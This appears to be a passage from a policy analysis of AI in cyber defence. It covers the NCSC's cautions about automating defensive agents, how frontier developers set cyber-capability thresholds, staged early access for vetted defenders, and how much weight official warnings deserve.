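If an agent is 10 per cent sure that an intruder controls a laptop, cutting the laptop off might prevent a $100,000 loss and cost $500 if the agent is wrong. The expected benefit is $10,000 and the expected cost is $450, so the agent should act. If it is equally unsure about an intruder in a payment system, it should not shut the system down to prevent a $1 million loss when a false alarm would cost $2 million. Chismon accepts that some uses are safe enough to automate, and the NCSC's framework for choosing them covers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and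 reversibility. He thinks organisations should start with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and maintain ordinary security in the meantime.

Other officials emphasise what defenders can do that attackers can't. The NCSC's annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's post, says the "structural advantage" will stay with defenders, who own their systems and can monitor and change them. AISI, which works with the NCSC, likewise proposes in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* using AI to harden systems and detect threats better.

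**Developers have given some defenders access to their best models before the public.** This helps until attackers have comparable models, which may take a few months, or a few weeks if a rival developer catches up.

**Defenders can attack their own systems.** In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC said that the government was finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. Chismon's own reasoning supports this reply to him, because a defender who runs an attacking agent against a copy of a network gets the same clear sign of success as an attacker, without risking the live system. The difficulty Chismon describes still applies when somebody has to change the real network.

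**Defenders can fix a flaw for good**, while attackers have to keep finding usable ones. Suppose developers add 100 serious flaws to a product each year and remove a fifth of those present. The number of flaws settles at 500, where removals equal additions. If AI raises the share removed to half, the number settles at 200. If faster programming also doubles the flaws added each year, it settles at 400, and most of the gain is lost. Developers no longer fix flaws in unsupported products, which is why officials repeatedly raise concerns about old equipment.

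These replies are more convincing about the long run than about the next year. Chismon was describing what defenders can safely automate today, and the annual review warns that their advantage is "not a given" and needs investment. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, similarly told Computer Weekly that keeping the balance would take many years of sustained effort and good policy. The two NCSC positions are compatible. Attackers could gain first because they can adopt AI without seeking approval, and defenders could gain more later if they do the slow work of repair and replacement.

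### How developers set their thresholds

AI developers publish safety policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The wording in this table, slightly shortened, comes from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' policies.

| Developer and level | Automating operations | Exploit writing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (either is enough) | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
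| OpenAI, Critical (either is enough) | Devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Runs extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Discovers new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Compromises a company-sized network protected by best practice | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software |
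| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI is sensible to treat either ability, automating cyber operations or writing exploits, as enough, because people can supply whatever the model lacks. A criminal gang that already knows how to move through networks may need only an exploit. A policy that required both abilities would not cover a model that is dangerous because it can write that exploit, even if it could never run the intrusion.

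Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, and the entries in the table are examples of this ability rather than separate tests. Google DeepMind's threshold is met when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This threshold is closer to what society cares about because it covers any kind of help. It is also harder to test, because a laboratory can count working exploits but has to estimate how many attackers would use them and how much damage would result.

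Amazon and Microsoft refer more directly to the attacker's skill. Amazon's threshold is met if a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Amazon compares the model's help with that of other publicly available research and tools, so it measures uplift in the sense Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Microsoft's highest level covers both a model that lets a low-skilled person exploit major flaws and one that helps a well-resourced expert develop new strategies. The Forum notes that most policies include little about experts, although experts may be able to do the most harm.

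Several important terms in these policies have no agreed meaning. The Forum found no consensus on how much uplift is "significant" or what counts as security "best practice". It can therefore be unclear whether a model has reached a given level. For example, a model that solved Zero Energy would not clearly meet Meta's definition of its first level, even though no earlier model could solve it, because Zero Energy's computers lacked recent fixes and Meta gives a fully patched network as an example of what that level requires.

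Developers apply the definitions themselves, and may do so before the evidence is complete. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end. The model completed none of Irregular's long scenarios, which was consistent with that uncertainty. OpenAI would have had less reason to act then if its policy had covered only the automation of whole operations.

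The evidence that GPT-6 Astra reaches at least the High level is much stronger, because the model wrote working zero-day exploits for a browser and an operating system. Whether it also meets the exploit-writing definition of Critical depends partly on how many systems count as "many", as OpenAI described only two such demonstrations in detail. Whether it meets the other definition of Critical depends on what counts as "hardened". Reasonable people could apply these definitions to the same results and disagree.

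### Early access for vetted defenders

Developers can act on these judgements through staged access. They give their most capable cyber model first to organisations they have vetted, and offer everyone else a version with tighter limits. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The policy makes sense if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, if the people chosen will use it to repair systems, and if attackers won't soon have an equivalent. The last condition limits how much time the policy can give defenders. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months.

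How fast defenders repair flaws during their head start matters about as much as how long it lasts. If they repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired 41 per cent after a five-month head start. Doubling the head start raises this to 65 per cent, and doubling the monthly repair rate instead raises it to 67 per cent. A developer can't easily lengthen its lead over rivals, but it can pay for people to check findings and help maintainers write fixes. Glasswing's backlog suggests that this help is scarcer than access to the model.

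Vetting can also exclude defenders who need help. The organisations easiest to verify are often large companies with good security teams, while the hospital or volunteer project with the most neglected software may have nobody to apply for access or use it. Developers therefore have to weigh the harm of misuse against the harm of leaving such defenders without help. The *International AI Safety Report* found that twice as many companies had published safety frameworks as a year earlier, but that there was still limited real-world evidence that the frameworks worked.

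### How much weight these judgements deserve

Official judgements are most useful where public evidence is scarcest. The NCSC, for example, may know about covert state attacks that no security company has described. Outsiders can't check such evidence, so a clear forecast with a date and a probability is more useful than a general warning.

Agreement between these bodies is also weaker confirmation than it might seem, because their judgements are not fully independent. Horne signed the Five Eyes statement and presented the annual review. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, then based its December warning on the result. AISI needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models without safeguards. Sharing expertise this way is sensible, but three warnings based largely on the same tests should not be counted as separate evidence.

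Developers and governments have interests that could bias their judgements in either direction. A developer that rates its model as dangerous also advertises the model's power, while a lower rating may let it sell to more customers with fewer restrictions. Security agencies gain attention and money when a threat looks serious, and are blamed if they fail to warn of one. Ciaran Martin acknowledged that there had been a lot of past hype about coming cyber catastrophes.

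The NCSC also has a programme to promote, called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that its AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, in some cases without human intervention. Peter Haigh, who wrote the December warning, had earlier set out the agency's plans for the programme. The claim that defenders will keep the advantage appeared in the same annual review that described the programme's first £60 million. Chismon's argument deserves some extra weight because it does not help promote the programme. He warned that agents are not yet ready to be relied on for defence while his own agency was building a national network of them.
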